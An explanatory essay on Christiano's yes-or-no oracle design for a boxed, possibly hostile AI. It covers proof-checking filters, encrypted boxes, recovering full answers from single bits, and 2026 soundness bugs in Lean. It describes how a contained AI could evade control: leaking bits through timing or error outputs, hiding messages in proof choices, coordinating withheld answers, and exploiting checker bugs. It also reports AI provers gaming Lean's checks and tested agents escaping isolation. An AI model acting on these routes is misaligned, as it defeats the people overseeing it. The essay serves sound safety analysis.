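# Yes-or-no oracle AI: checked proofs, punishment, and genies that do not answer

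## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. Such a system seems safer than one that can act, though a very capable one with bad aims could still do harm because people act on its answers. The yes-or-no oracle is an attempt to minimize this influence. Its owners put a question to an AI they do not trust, the AI submits a solution to a checking program, and the owners see only the program's verdict, which is yes if it received a valid solution and no otherwise. They reward the AI for a yes and destroy it for a no.

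Paul Christiano proposed the design in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, posted on LessWrong on 20 December 2010. On the forum, an "unfriendly" AI is one whose goals leave out human welfare. Christiano later rejected the scheme, adding an undated note to the post that reads "This scheme doesn't work at all". He repeated this verdict in a reply to a commenter around 2012, having come to accept that separate AIs might coordinate to withhold answers without communicating. In the same reply, he wrote that his preceding post, on how to build the box, had held up "surprisingly well".

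The retraction therefore does not rule out the whole design, which combines a box, a checker, a method for assembling long answers from single bits, and a scheme of reward and punishment. A flaw in the incentives does not make the checker less reliable, so each part needs to be examined separately.

### The genie in the bottle

Christiano presented the problem as a story about someone who owns a bottle with a genie inside. The genie is far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers together, hates its owner, and wants to destroy human civilization. It can affect the world only by speaking through a magical filter, and the owner can have the filter do anything to a message before letting it out.

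So far the owner gains nothing, because a genie that suspects a trick can keep silent. The story therefore gives the owner a way to reward or punish it. The owner can free the genie into the otherworld it came from, where it can no longer touch human affairs, or destroy it for good by throwing the bottle into the fires of Mount Doom. By assumption, the genie cares more about which of these happens to it than about destroying humanity. The owner can also conjure new genies at will, which matters because the scheme uses many of them.

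Under the post, a commenter named timtyler objected that nobody could release a real superintelligence without large consequences. Another, DSimon, thought the otherworld was inessential and proposed a simpler version, in which the AI's only goal is to have a certain button pushed, and pushing it also shuts the AI down. Such an AI could be extremely hostile and still want something its owners can give. In Christiano's own non-magical version, which is similar, the AI tries to get a reward button pressed before a punishment button.

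In the yes-or-no design, a genie is one run of a capable and possibly hostile AI, which the owner creates for a single question and then releases or destroys. Other writers on the subject use the word differently. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a genie is an AI that tries to achieve its owner's wishes, and an oracle is one that only answers questions. Christiano's genie never carries out a wish, so in those terms it is a kind of oracle. The box is the physical and software barrier that leaves the genie one output channel, and the filter sits on that channel, between the genie and the humans.

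### Questions with checkable answers

The owner's leverage is most useful on constraint satisfaction problems, where the solution is a message that meets many conditions, all of which a machine can test. Christiano's examples are a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers) and a physical theory that accounts for a large body of unexplained experimental data.

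Sudoku is an everyday example. A hard puzzle can take an evening to solve, but a filled-in grid takes only a minute or two to check. The checker confirms that every row, column and block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. For the question "Does this puzzle have a solution?", the filled-in grid is a certificate, meaning a message that lets a checker quickly confirm that the answer is yes.

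Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions that work like this. A class of questions is in NP if there is a checking program V, which runs in a time bounded by some polynomial in the length of the question, with two properties:

- If the answer to question x is yes, then some certificate w of moderate length (again polynomial in the length of x) makes V(x, w) accept.
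- If the answer is no, then V(x, w) rejects for every w whatsoever.

When the true answer is no, the checker V rejects every message, which is the important property for dealing with a hostile genie. However intelligent the genie is, it cannot find a message that V will accept. A false yes, a report that the genie found a solution when it did not, therefore cannot occur as long as V works correctly on every message.

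One such question is whether a theorem has a proof of at most n symbols, provided that the proof is in a formal language where a program can verify each step. jimrandomh, a commenter who defended the scheme, pointed out that the work of checking a proof grows in proportion to its length n, while a blind search has 2ⁿ strings of n bits to try. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ candidates. There are better methods than blind search, and nobody has proved that fast methods for all NP problems do not exist (this is the P versus NP question). Most computer scientists expect that they do not, and a genie is valuable because it is much better than humans at finding what humans can only check.

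However, the definition provides a certificate only for yes. When no valid certificate reaches the filter, the theorem may have no short proof, the genie may have failed to find one, or the genie may have found one and withheld it. The last case is a false no, meaning that the genie could have given a solution but did not. Christiano assumes a genie that is very clever but not omniscient, so the owner is asking "can you find a proof?" rather than "is there a proof?", a distinction that Oscar_Cunningham pressed in the comments.

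### Two attempts at a safe answer

Christiano's first attempt is a filter that blocks everything except valid solutions, so whatever the owner reads is correct. The owner commits in advance to freeing the genie as soon as a solution comes through and to destroying it if none does.

Correctness is weak protection, because a hard problem usually has a great many correct solutions and the genie chooses which one to send. Christiano gives the example of a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis that also encodes a terrible threat, which frightens or tricks the reader into giving the genie more influence. In another example, the owner runs a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies but is also a destructive AI.

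Suppose a long proof contains 1,000 places where the genie can choose between two equally valid forms, such as the order of two independent lemmas or the name of a variable. That makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ valid proofs, so the genie can encode any 1,000-bit message, or 125 characters at eight bits each, by choosing which one to give. Real proofs allow far more choices than this, in strategy as well as wording.

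This was also the central issue in an argument in the comments. Vladimir Nesov asked why the owner should not request the answer outright if the genie has a reason to be honest. jimrandomh replied that even an honest genie would choose, among all possible answers, one that is "correct, honest, and maximally poisonous to you." The owner has to remove every freedom the genie has except the freedom to be correct. Christiano had made the same distinction in his preceding post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. If a problem has a unique and verifiable answer, the owner can look at it once it passes the check, but if there are several answers, the AI influences the owner by choosing among them.

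Christiano's second attempt keeps the solution inside. The filter still checks it but tells the owner only whether a valid solution arrived. The genie can now produce only a yes or a no, and the owner can think through both before asking, which nobody could do with a book-length proof. If the reward and punishment work as intended, the genie cannot even choose freely between the two, because it will produce a yes whenever it can.

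The drawback is that the owner asks for a proof and learns only that one exists. This establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't provide a cure, a design or a program. Christiano's answer is that a series of yes-or-no questions, each put to a fresh genie, can recover a complete solution piece by piece. This makes the scheme depend more heavily on the genies' incentives. A single genie that withholds an answer sends one misleading bit, but many genies withholding answers according to a common plan could steer the owner toward the solution the filter was meant to exclude.

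### The debate about boxing

By 2010, the idea of confining a dangerous AI was already old on LessWrong and out of favour. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, had found fault with each of the usual proposals. One was to build an AI that only answers questions, which would supposedly need no goals. He argued that it would need goals to think at all, because something must drive it to gather information, choose methods and pick one answer from the enormous space of possible responses. Another was to confine the AI to a solid box with only a text channel. He replied that the people reading the text are the weak point, since human beings "are not secure systems".

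Yudkowsky had some evidence for this from his AI-box experiments, in which he played a boxed AI and argued by text with a volunteer gatekeeper, who stood to receive $10 for not letting him out. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that he persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts. Five games are too few to estimate a success rate, and a gatekeeper who risks $10 has far less at stake than one who risks the world. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that words alone would never persuade anyone to open the box.

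Christiano's filter is a good reply to the worry about persuasion, because an AI can't argue through a single bit when the listener has already considered both possible values. It does much less about the other worry. The yes-or-no design requires an AI with goals in which release or a pressed button outweighs everything else it might want. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that clever schemes for handing a task to an untrusted AI tend to run into the original hard problem again, hidden in their second step. Much of the dispute over the design is about whether "make it care most about the button" is such a step.

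In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano proposed boxing the AI by running it in encrypted form, so that its computation would have no detectable effect on the world except through a filter. He left open what to do with an AI in such a box, a question he tried to answer in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*

Academic work on the same questions appeared soon afterwards. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined methods for controlling an oracle AI and concluded that oracles might generally be safer than unrestricted AI but remain potentially dangerous. The shorter *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds a reason to pursue oracles. Groups with opposed politics would disagree about what values to build into an AI that acts freely, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and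 answers accurately.

That paper also considers an oracle restricted to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Such an oracle would need considerably longer to manipulate people, but it could still pass a secret message over many questions or steer human affairs through its answers. Christiano's design is similar, except that a program checks what the genie submits and decides whether the answer is yes, whereas the restricted oracle can say yes to anything. The genie therefore cannot give a false yes, but it can still give a false no, and so might still spread a message over many answers.

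In what he called an extremely important disclaimer, Christiano said that he did not think AI boxing was a good idea and would much rather nobody ever came near an unfriendly "foom", the forum's word for an AI that rapidly improves itself to overwhelming power. He worked on boxing anyway because people may have little control over when such an AI becomes possible, and a friendly one may not be ready in time. He also thought that rigorous work on boxing was a good first step toward AI designs that are safe at their foundations. He worried that a careful person might read the argument, decide that boxes can work, and become less careful. But he judged that risk small, and thought it more likely that readers who followed the precautions in detail would come away with a better sense of the danger.

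### One round, from question to verdict

1. The owner picks a question whose yes answer has a certificate, and loads the filter with a proof checker, the program that decides whether a proposed solution is valid.
2. The owner creates a new genie inside the box and gives it the question. The genie may know the whole arrangement, including what follows a yes and what follows a no.
3. The genie has a fixed time, ten minutes in Christiano's example, to hand the filter a message.
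4. The proof checker tests the message. Only a valid certificate passes, and silence counts as a failure.
5. At exactly ten minutes, however early the message came, the filter shows the owner one bit, yes or no. The message stays inside.
6. On a yes, the owner releases the genie or presses its reward button. On a no, the owner destroys it, whether it held a solution back or never had one to give.

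## The box and the filter: how a proof becomes one bit

Suppose the owner asks for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at most a billion symbols long, and the genie sends the filter a file four minutes into the ten-minute window. The filter rejects the file if it is over the limit. Otherwise, the proof checker checks each line. If every line is valid and the last line is the Riemann hypothesis, the filter records a yes, and otherwise a no. It then erases the file, because a stored copy would be a long message from the genie that someone might later read. The owner's screen shows the verdict only when the ten minutes are up.

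The filter must also show the same plain no if the checker crashes, the file arrives late, or the check runs out of time. If a malformed file could crash the checker and show the owner an error message, the genie could choose among three outcomes instead of two, which would let it send log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits instead of one.

### Why the verdict has to wait

A genie that has a proof can choose when to send it. If the filter reported each verdict immediately, and the owner noticed the time to the nearest second, the genie could say yes at any of 600 distinguishable times, or no by sending nothing. A choice among these 601 outcomes carries log₂ 601 ≈ 9.2 bits. A log that recorded milliseconds would raise this to about 19 bits. Even with the coarser clock, a hundred genies following a common plan could send about 920 bits, enough for 115 characters of text.

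Reporting at a fixed time leaves only two possible outcomes per genie, so each genie can convey at most one bit. A commenter under *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* asked about a genie that has no answer and stalls for as long as possible. Christiano replied that the genie gains nothing, because it cannot affect the world if it cannot change the filter's output.

His version of the rule needs a small adjustment. The filter accepts files until the ten-minute mark and reports right then, so it has no time to check a file that arrives in the last second. The owner can close submissions earlier or report later, as long as neither time depends on anything the genie does.

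### Why checking is easy and finding is hard

The program in the filter checks the proofs, and the only solution people read is the one they rebuild from the bits at the end. Some readers of the thread thought that the owner would have to check the proofs personally, and one asked how the method could then beat a brute-force search. Having a program check the proofs also protects people. Under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a commenter pointed out that a proof which dozens of people had to read would give a hostile author plenty of opportunities to manipulate them.

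Another commenter suspected that Christiano had only moved the difficulty into the filter. The commenter asked how the filter could be powerful enough to recognize a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still be safe from manipulation by a genie much smarter than its makers.

A very simple program can check a formal proof. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One rule, modus ponens, allows the line "Q" if the lines "P" and "if P then Q" already appear. Suppose line 3,012 is marked as following from lines 17 and 2,950 by this rule. The checker compares symbols to confirm that line 2,950 consists of "if", the exact text of line 17, "then", and the exact text of line 3,012. It doesn't need to know what any of the lines mean. Writing a proof is harder because it requires deciding, at every step, which line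 to write next.

Christiano's example has since become a real case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news page, dates the main work from 6 October to 16 November. It also reports that the checking program nanoda accepted the proof in about 27 minutes 42 seconds and another, con-leche, in about 3 minutes 15 seconds. Checking the proof therefore took minutes after a six-week search, but a filter that used nanoda would have needed a later reporting time than Christiano's.

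### The dispute over Gödel's theorem

The longest technical argument in the 2010 thread began when a commenter claimed that an unhackable filter is impossible in principle. The commenter argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to any filter complex enough to be useful. Some messages would therefore always make the filter behave unexpectedly, and the AI would find one that tricks it into running a program that lets the AI out.

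In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can check, has a sentence in its language that the system can neither prove nor disprove. This limits which proofs exist, but it doesn't limit anyone's ability to tell whether a given file is a proof. Christiano pointed out that the theorem assumes a program that can tell.

Other commenters said the mistake came from confusing a theorem prover with a proof checker. A theorem prover searches for a proof of a given statement, and if the statement is G, it may search forever. A proof checker only reads through a finished file, so it stops after a finite number of steps. If the genie sends a supposed proof of G, the checker will reach a line that does not follow, because G has no proof. One commenter noted that a programmer could write the checker in a language that allows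 only loops of limited length, in which every program halts.

The first commenter also argued that nobody can prove software secure, because there are far too many possible inputs to explore. Christiano answered that by the same reasoning nobody could ever prove that x⁵ + y⁵ = z⁵ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved it with one argument that covers all the numbers at once, and a proof about a program can cover all its inputs in the same way.

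A yes from a correct checker means that the formal system T contains a proof of the theorem with at most n symbols, even if T also proves false statements. To conclude that the theorem is true, the owner must also place some trust in T, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that how much the owner must trust T depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a mechanical test, a form that logicians call Π₁. If T proved a false claim of this form, some number would fail the test, and T could also prove that failure by carrying out the calculation. T would then prove both the claim and its negation. So if T is consistent, every Π₁ claim it proves is true. For other kinds of theorem, the owner generally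 needs the stronger assumption that T is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. None of this worried Christiano, who was willing to risk the universe on his strong belief that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is consistent.

### Bugs in real checkers

The objection still holds in practice, because programs have bugs. One commenter in the thread said that bug-free and exploit-free proof checkers already existed. Another assumed one error per million lines of code and estimated a 99.9% chance that a checker has none, which fits a program of about 1,000 lines. The commenter then corrected the rate to one error per 10,000 lines, which lowers the chance to about 90% for a program of the same length. These rates also describe ordinary software, whose users are not searching for an input that breaks it.

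Most of the recent evidence comes from Lean. Its designers confine the checking to a small part of the system, the kernel, so that errors in the editor or in the tools that help people write proofs should do no harm. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a proof verified by Lean as trustworthy "modulo" the correctness of the kernel. A soundness bug lets someone produce an accepted proof of the statement False. Any statement follows from False, so a genie that knew of one such bug could get a yes to every question.

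The first AI systems to get invalid proofs accepted did so without attacking the kernel. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs, exploited a bug in how older versions of Lean handled `apply?`, a command that searches for useful lemmas. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that at least three of the model's claimed solutions to benchmark problems were invalid for this reason. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes one such proof. It looked like a normal proof by induction, but when the usual methods failed on the inductive step, the code fell back on `apply?`, and Lean silently treated the step as proved. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

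DeepSeek's model need not have been hostile. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* warns that provers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for each success, will exploit any loophole in the check that increases their reward. Christiano's genie has the same incentive, since the filter's verdict determines its reward.

Other errors were in the software Lean runs on. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) attributes this to a fault in the function that extracts parts of text strings. Its researchers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was not in the kernel's logic, but it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

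On 22 July 2026, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, released a fix for a soundness bug in the kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down the danger, because an attacker could use the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug also did not affect the procedure that Lean FRO recommends for possibly dishonest proofs, which uses a separate tool called comparator to check the proof against a conservative set of axioms.

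Three days later that procedure turned out to be vulnerable too. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited an error in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types, which are data types defined partly in terms of themselves. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug worked even against comparator. Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both.

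In September the developers closed three more routes to a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains how they worked:

- The kernel kept a record of expressions it had found to be equal and merged them into groups, so that if A equalled B and B equalled C, it took A to equal C. Its equality test sometimes misses true equalities, however, so the answer to a question could depend on which questions had come before. A crafted input turned this inconsistency into a proof of False.
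- When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it answered that it was not, when it should have rejected the expression. The wrong answer switched off a safeguard.
- Lean counts how many references each object in memory has, using a 32-bit counter. Someone with at least 18 GB of free memory could push the counter past its maximum, so that it started again from zero and corrupted the object.

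Lean FRO adds that these bugs matter only to people who check proofs from an untrusted source, as the owner of a genie does. Memory corruption is especially worrying because in other software it often lets an attacker run their own code, and the attacker could then do more than obtain a false yes.

Lean's developers are not especially careless. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz affair, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

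The usual remedy is to run several checkers and accept only proofs that pass all of them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. If three checkers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a bad proof, all three would accept one bad proof in a billion. This calculation is less reassuring when the author is hostile. Kumar's file got past two checkers through two unrelated bugs, and nanoda shared the second of the three September bugs with the official kernel.

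The checks on the Riemann proof took account of these lessons. Mint reports that the verifiers exported the proof to an inert format, so that malicious code in the original files could not run, and then used several checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This is the strongest protection available, but it has limits. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* points out that a proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical model of its execution, which the physical machine may not match. Checkers also cannot determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper.

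Each added checker can also reject a valid proof. HeadTopics reports that lean4lean, another independent checker, at first hit its computation limit on five of the 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof, and accepted them only after the person running it raised the limit. In Christiano's scheme, the filter would have reported a no, and the owner would have destroyed the genie even though its proof was valid.

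Lean's kernel supports nested types, cached comparisons and fast arithmetic on huge numbers because people want proofs that are convenient to write and quick to check. Several of the 2026 bugs were in features of this kind. The owner needs such features less than ordinary mathematicians do, because a genie can write out every step in a much simpler logic. This allows a much smaller checker, though the proof files are longer and take longer to check.

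The disadvantage is that the owner may not get a second chance. The people who found the kernel bugs of 2026 reported them, and the developers fixed them. A genie would use such a bug and conceal it, and a genie that was certain to be destroyed because it had no valid proof would have every reason to look for a bug.

### The encrypted box

Everything so far assumes that the filter is the genie's only way out, and the record of real test environments gives little support to that assumption. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* analyses a breach in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ordinary isolation did not contain those agents, so we should not expect it to contain Christiano's genie.

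Christiano wanted a box that did not depend on anticipating every escape route. Even a computer with no network connection gives off heat and radio waves, and he thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. He therefore chose fully homomorphic encryption for the box in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. This kind of encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Craig Gentry had recently shown that it is possible if a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is too hard for any computer to solve.

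A toy scheme with whole numbers shows how anyone can compute on encrypted data. The secret key is an odd number, say p = 101. To encrypt a bit, take a small number that is even for 0 and odd for 1, and add a multiple of p. The bit 1 might become 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and the bit 0 might become 2 + 5 × 101 = 507. To decrypt, divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd or even. Suppose a stranger who does not know p adds the two encrypted numbers and gets 1,217. The remainder is 5, which is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1. The stranger has computed "exactly one of these bits is 1" without learning either bit. Multiplying the encrypted numbers computes "both bits are 1". The product is 359,970, with remainder 6, so it correctly decrypts to 0. These two operations, together with a constant 1, are enough to build any computation. However, the small numbers grow with each step, and decryption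 fails once they are too large compared with p. Gentry found a way to make them small again without revealing the key.

Applied to the yes-or-no design, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The owner creates a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting, and keeps the secret key well away from the machine that will run the genie.
2. The owner encrypts the genie's program and the question with the public key.
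3. The machine runs the genie in encrypted form for a fixed number of steps. Everything the genie writes is encrypted too.
4. The machine runs the proof checker on the encrypted output and obtains a single encrypted bit.
5. The owner decrypts that bit and nothing else.

In the original post, the program in step 4 tested whether the AI had written the code of a provably friendly successor. If it had, the machine ran the successor in encrypted form and the owner decrypted the successor's output. Christiano considered that test, not the quarantine, the weak point of the scheme. A proof checker is far simpler to build than such a test.

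Christiano argues for the box by contradiction. If an efficient test could detect the encrypted genie's effect on its surroundings, anyone could apply the same test to an encrypted harmless program of the same size. The test would distinguish the two without the secret key, which would break the encryption. So as long as the encryption is secure, running the genie has no detectable effect on the world beyond the bit that the owner decrypts. The guarantee also covers timing, because the machine carries out the same operations whatever the encrypted bits are. But it depends on the lattice problem being hard, which nobody has proved.

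Running an encrypted program takes an enormous amount of computation. In an early version of the whole-number scheme, each encrypted bit is about λ⁵ bits long, where λ sets the level of security. With λ = 100, that is 10¹⁰ bits, or more than a gigabyte to store a single bit. Later schemes are much more efficient, but an encrypted program still cannot skip any of its data, since skipping would reveal which parts matter. Christiano acknowledged in 2010 that the known methods were very inefficient, and expected their speed and theoretical basis to improve over the following years and decades.

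Christiano also identified a physical weakness. The owner must eventually use the secret key to decrypt the bit, and a computer that handles a key usually leaks some information about it as radiation. A sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from sensor readings that include this radiation. He suggested doing the decryption on a quantum computer, which could probably guarantee that no data leaked. For anyone who wanted a formal proof of security, he proposed shredding the key, though revealing the final message would then require a new cryptographic tool.

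## Rebuilding a full answer from single bits

After a yes, the owner knows a proof exists but has not seen it. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano describes how the owner can recover the proof by asking further yes-or-no questions, each about a narrower set of candidate proofs, until only one remains. Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it turns finding a solution into a series of questions about whether one exists.

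### One bit at a time

The owner first looks for the shortest length that gets a yes. One genie has to supply a proof that is one bit long, the next a proof that is two bits long, and so on until a genie succeeds. The owner then works out the proof one bit at a time, asking first for a proof of that length that begins with 0 and, if there is none, for one that begins with 1. The owner keeps the bits already known and asks about the next one in the same way. The filter needs only a small addition to count the bits in the file and compare the first few with the required prefix.

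Suppose messages are 4 bits long and the valid solutions are 0110, 1011 and 1101. The owner doesn't know this, and asks:

| Question | Solutions that would pass | Verdict | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| "0?" | 0110 | yes | 0 |
| "00?" | none | no | 01 |
| "010?" | none | no | 011 |
| "0110?" | 0110 | yes | 0110 |

The owner works out the second bit from a no. The first verdict showed that some solution begins with 0, so if none begins with 00, one must begin with 01. The third bit follows in the same way. By the end, the owner has the full answer, 0110, and has released two genies and destroyed two that had nothing to submit.

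Inferring a bit from a no is slightly risky even when every genie does its best, because a genie may miss a solution. Christiano's version follows each no with a question about the other half, which in this example adds "01?" and "011?". Every bit of the result is then supported by a yes that the filter has checked. If both halves get a no, some genie has failed to find a solution that an earlier genie found, and the owner can ask again.

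With these extra questions, the method needs at most two questions per bit, the figure Christiano gives. jimrandomh also arrived at 2n questions for an n-bit proof, but counted n to find the length and n more to find the bits. For 4-bit messages this saves very little, since there are only 16 strings to try. A 1,000-bit proof takes about 2,000 questions, while a blind search has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ strings to try. Checking is also fast, since each check takes time proportional to n and all of them together take time proportional to n². jimrandomh warned that running the genies might take far more computation than this, as nobody had said how much a genie needs.

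No other set of yes-or-no questions could do much better. A series of q verdicts has at most 2^q possible outcomes, and the solution might be any of 2^n strings, so the owner needs about n verdicts to identify it.

### Why honest genies have no choice

In the example, a genie that could send its solution directly could choose any of three. But if the genies are honest, the prefix method always produces 0110, the solution that comes first in dictionary order, because each verdict depends only on whether a solution with the given prefix exists.

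Some of the genies can choose what to submit. If the owner had started with "1?", the genie could have submitted either 1011 or 1101. But the filter would have reported a yes and erased the file in both cases, so the choice would not have affected the next question. The owner has more influence than the genies. If the owner asks about 1 before 0 at every step, the answers are yes to "1?", yes to "11?", no to "111?" and yes to "1101?", and the result is 1101.

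The genies don't need to have the same solution in mind, or any particular one, because each question is about the whole set of solutions, which is the same for every genie. This answers an objection from Vladimir Nesov. He argued that if the genies answer independently, the owner can't expect them all to be talking about the same solution, and that if they are all talking about the same one, they can pick it just as a single genie would.

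In the original example, the result could have been 1011 only if the genie that received "0?" had withheld 0110 and accepted destruction when it could have earned its release. Genies that lied together could steer the result this way, but some of them would have to make that sacrifice.

Christiano claimed that honest genies have "exactly zero influence" over the solution, in a sense he admitted was difficult to formalize. But real genies are not omniscient, so the owner gets the first solution they can find, which may not be the first one that exists. The result therefore depends on the genies' abilities, even if not on their wishes.

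One commenter asked whether a single question could yield the full solution. The genie would send a solution with a proof that no shorter one exists, and the filter would check the proof and release only the solution. Christiano replied that the genie probably couldn't write such a proof. He expected that a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could prove they had found its shortest proof. Another commenter pointed out that a program could determine whether a proof is the shortest by checking every shorter string, but this becomes impractical beyond about 2⁷⁰ strings.

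### Eighty questions for a trillion bits

The prefix method is too slow for very long proofs. A trillion-bit proof needs about two trillion questions, which would take about 38 million years at ten minutes each. Christiano said a faster method needs only about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours.

The owner can easily get part of the saving by using binary search to find the length, provided that the questions have the form "Is there a proof of at most L bits?" A yes for some L implies a yes for every larger L, so each verdict halves the range of possible lengths. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so 40 questions are enough.

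A commenter objected that the same trick couldn't find the content. Forty more verdicts have only 2⁴⁰ possible outcomes, far too few to pick out the first solution in dictionary order from up to 2ⁿ strings. Christiano agreed, but his fast method produces a random solution instead of the first one, and in the last round the filter lets out a whole message. The earlier verdicts make sure that only one message can pass.

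They do this with random constraints. To make one, the owner flips a coin for each position in the message to decide whether to include it, then flips once more to choose "odd" or "even". A solution meets the constraint if the number of 1s in the included positions matches that choice.

In the 4-bit example, suppose the first constraint requires an odd number of 1s in positions 1 and 3. The solutions 0110 and 1101 each have one 1 there and pass, while 1011 has two and fails. A second constraint requires an even number of 1s in positions 1 and 2. Now 0110 fails and 1101 passes, so 1101 is the only solution left.

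Any given solution meets a random constraint with probability exactly 1/2, because the last coin decides between odd and even. Two different solutions also pass or fail independently of each other. They differ in at least one position, and including that position changes whether their counts are both odd or both even, rather than one of each. A coin decides whether to include it, so if one solution passes, the other still has a 1/2 chance of passing. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) describes this independence as crucial to ApproxMC, a program that estimates how many solutions a logical formula has.

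If there are N solutions, k constraints leave N/2ᵏ of them on average. The owner wants k close to log₂ N, which leaves about one solution, but doesn't know N. The owner can find the right k with a second binary search. The owner writes a long list of random constraints and asks, for various values of k, "Is there a proof that also meets the first k constraints on the list?"

The list of constraints has to stay the same for every question. *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* (2017) notes that this kind of search works only if the solutions that meet k + 1 constraints are a subset of those that meet k. The verdicts then change from yes to no just once as k increases. If the owner drew new constraints for each question, a no at k = 500 would not rule out a yes at k = 600.

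An n-bit message has at most 2ⁿ possible values, so log₂ N is at most n. For a trillion-bit proof, k therefore lies between zero and a trillion, and the second search takes another 40 questions, which brings the total to Christiano's figure of about 80.

The figure holds only if the owner knows in advance that a trillion bits will be enough. Otherwise, the owner can try lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until one gets a yes, then repeatedly halve the range between the last two. This roughly doubles the number of questions needed to find the length, from 40 to 80. The same approach can save questions when the right number is much smaller than the maximum. This is often true of the number of constraints, so *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) uses the approach to find it. If only about 1,000 constraints are necessary, doubling and then halving finds the number in about 20 questions, even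 when the message is a trillion bits long.

The number of constraints at which the verdicts change is a good estimate of log₂ N. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) restates a standard bound, which implies that if the owner uses five fewer constraints than log₂ N, the chance that at least one solution survives is more than 96%. With five more than log₂ N, the average number of survivors is 1/32, so the chance that any survive is at most about 3%. The estimate is therefore within five of the true value at least 93% of the time.

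### The result of Valiant and Vazirani

Christiano's method comes from a theorem about Boolean formulas with only one solution. These formulas combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and a solution is a setting of the variables that makes the formula true. Deciding whether a solution exists is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A program can translate any NP question into SAT, including the owner's questions about proofs.

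Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, showed that a guarantee of at most one solution does not make SAT easier in the worst case. They added random constraints to a formula, so that any solution to the new formula also solves the original, and a formula with no solution still has none. If the original has any solutions, there is a reasonable chance that the new formula has exactly one. Someone with a fast method for formulas with at most one solution could therefore test any formula by adding random constraints, applying the method, and repeating until the chance of missing a solution was negligible.

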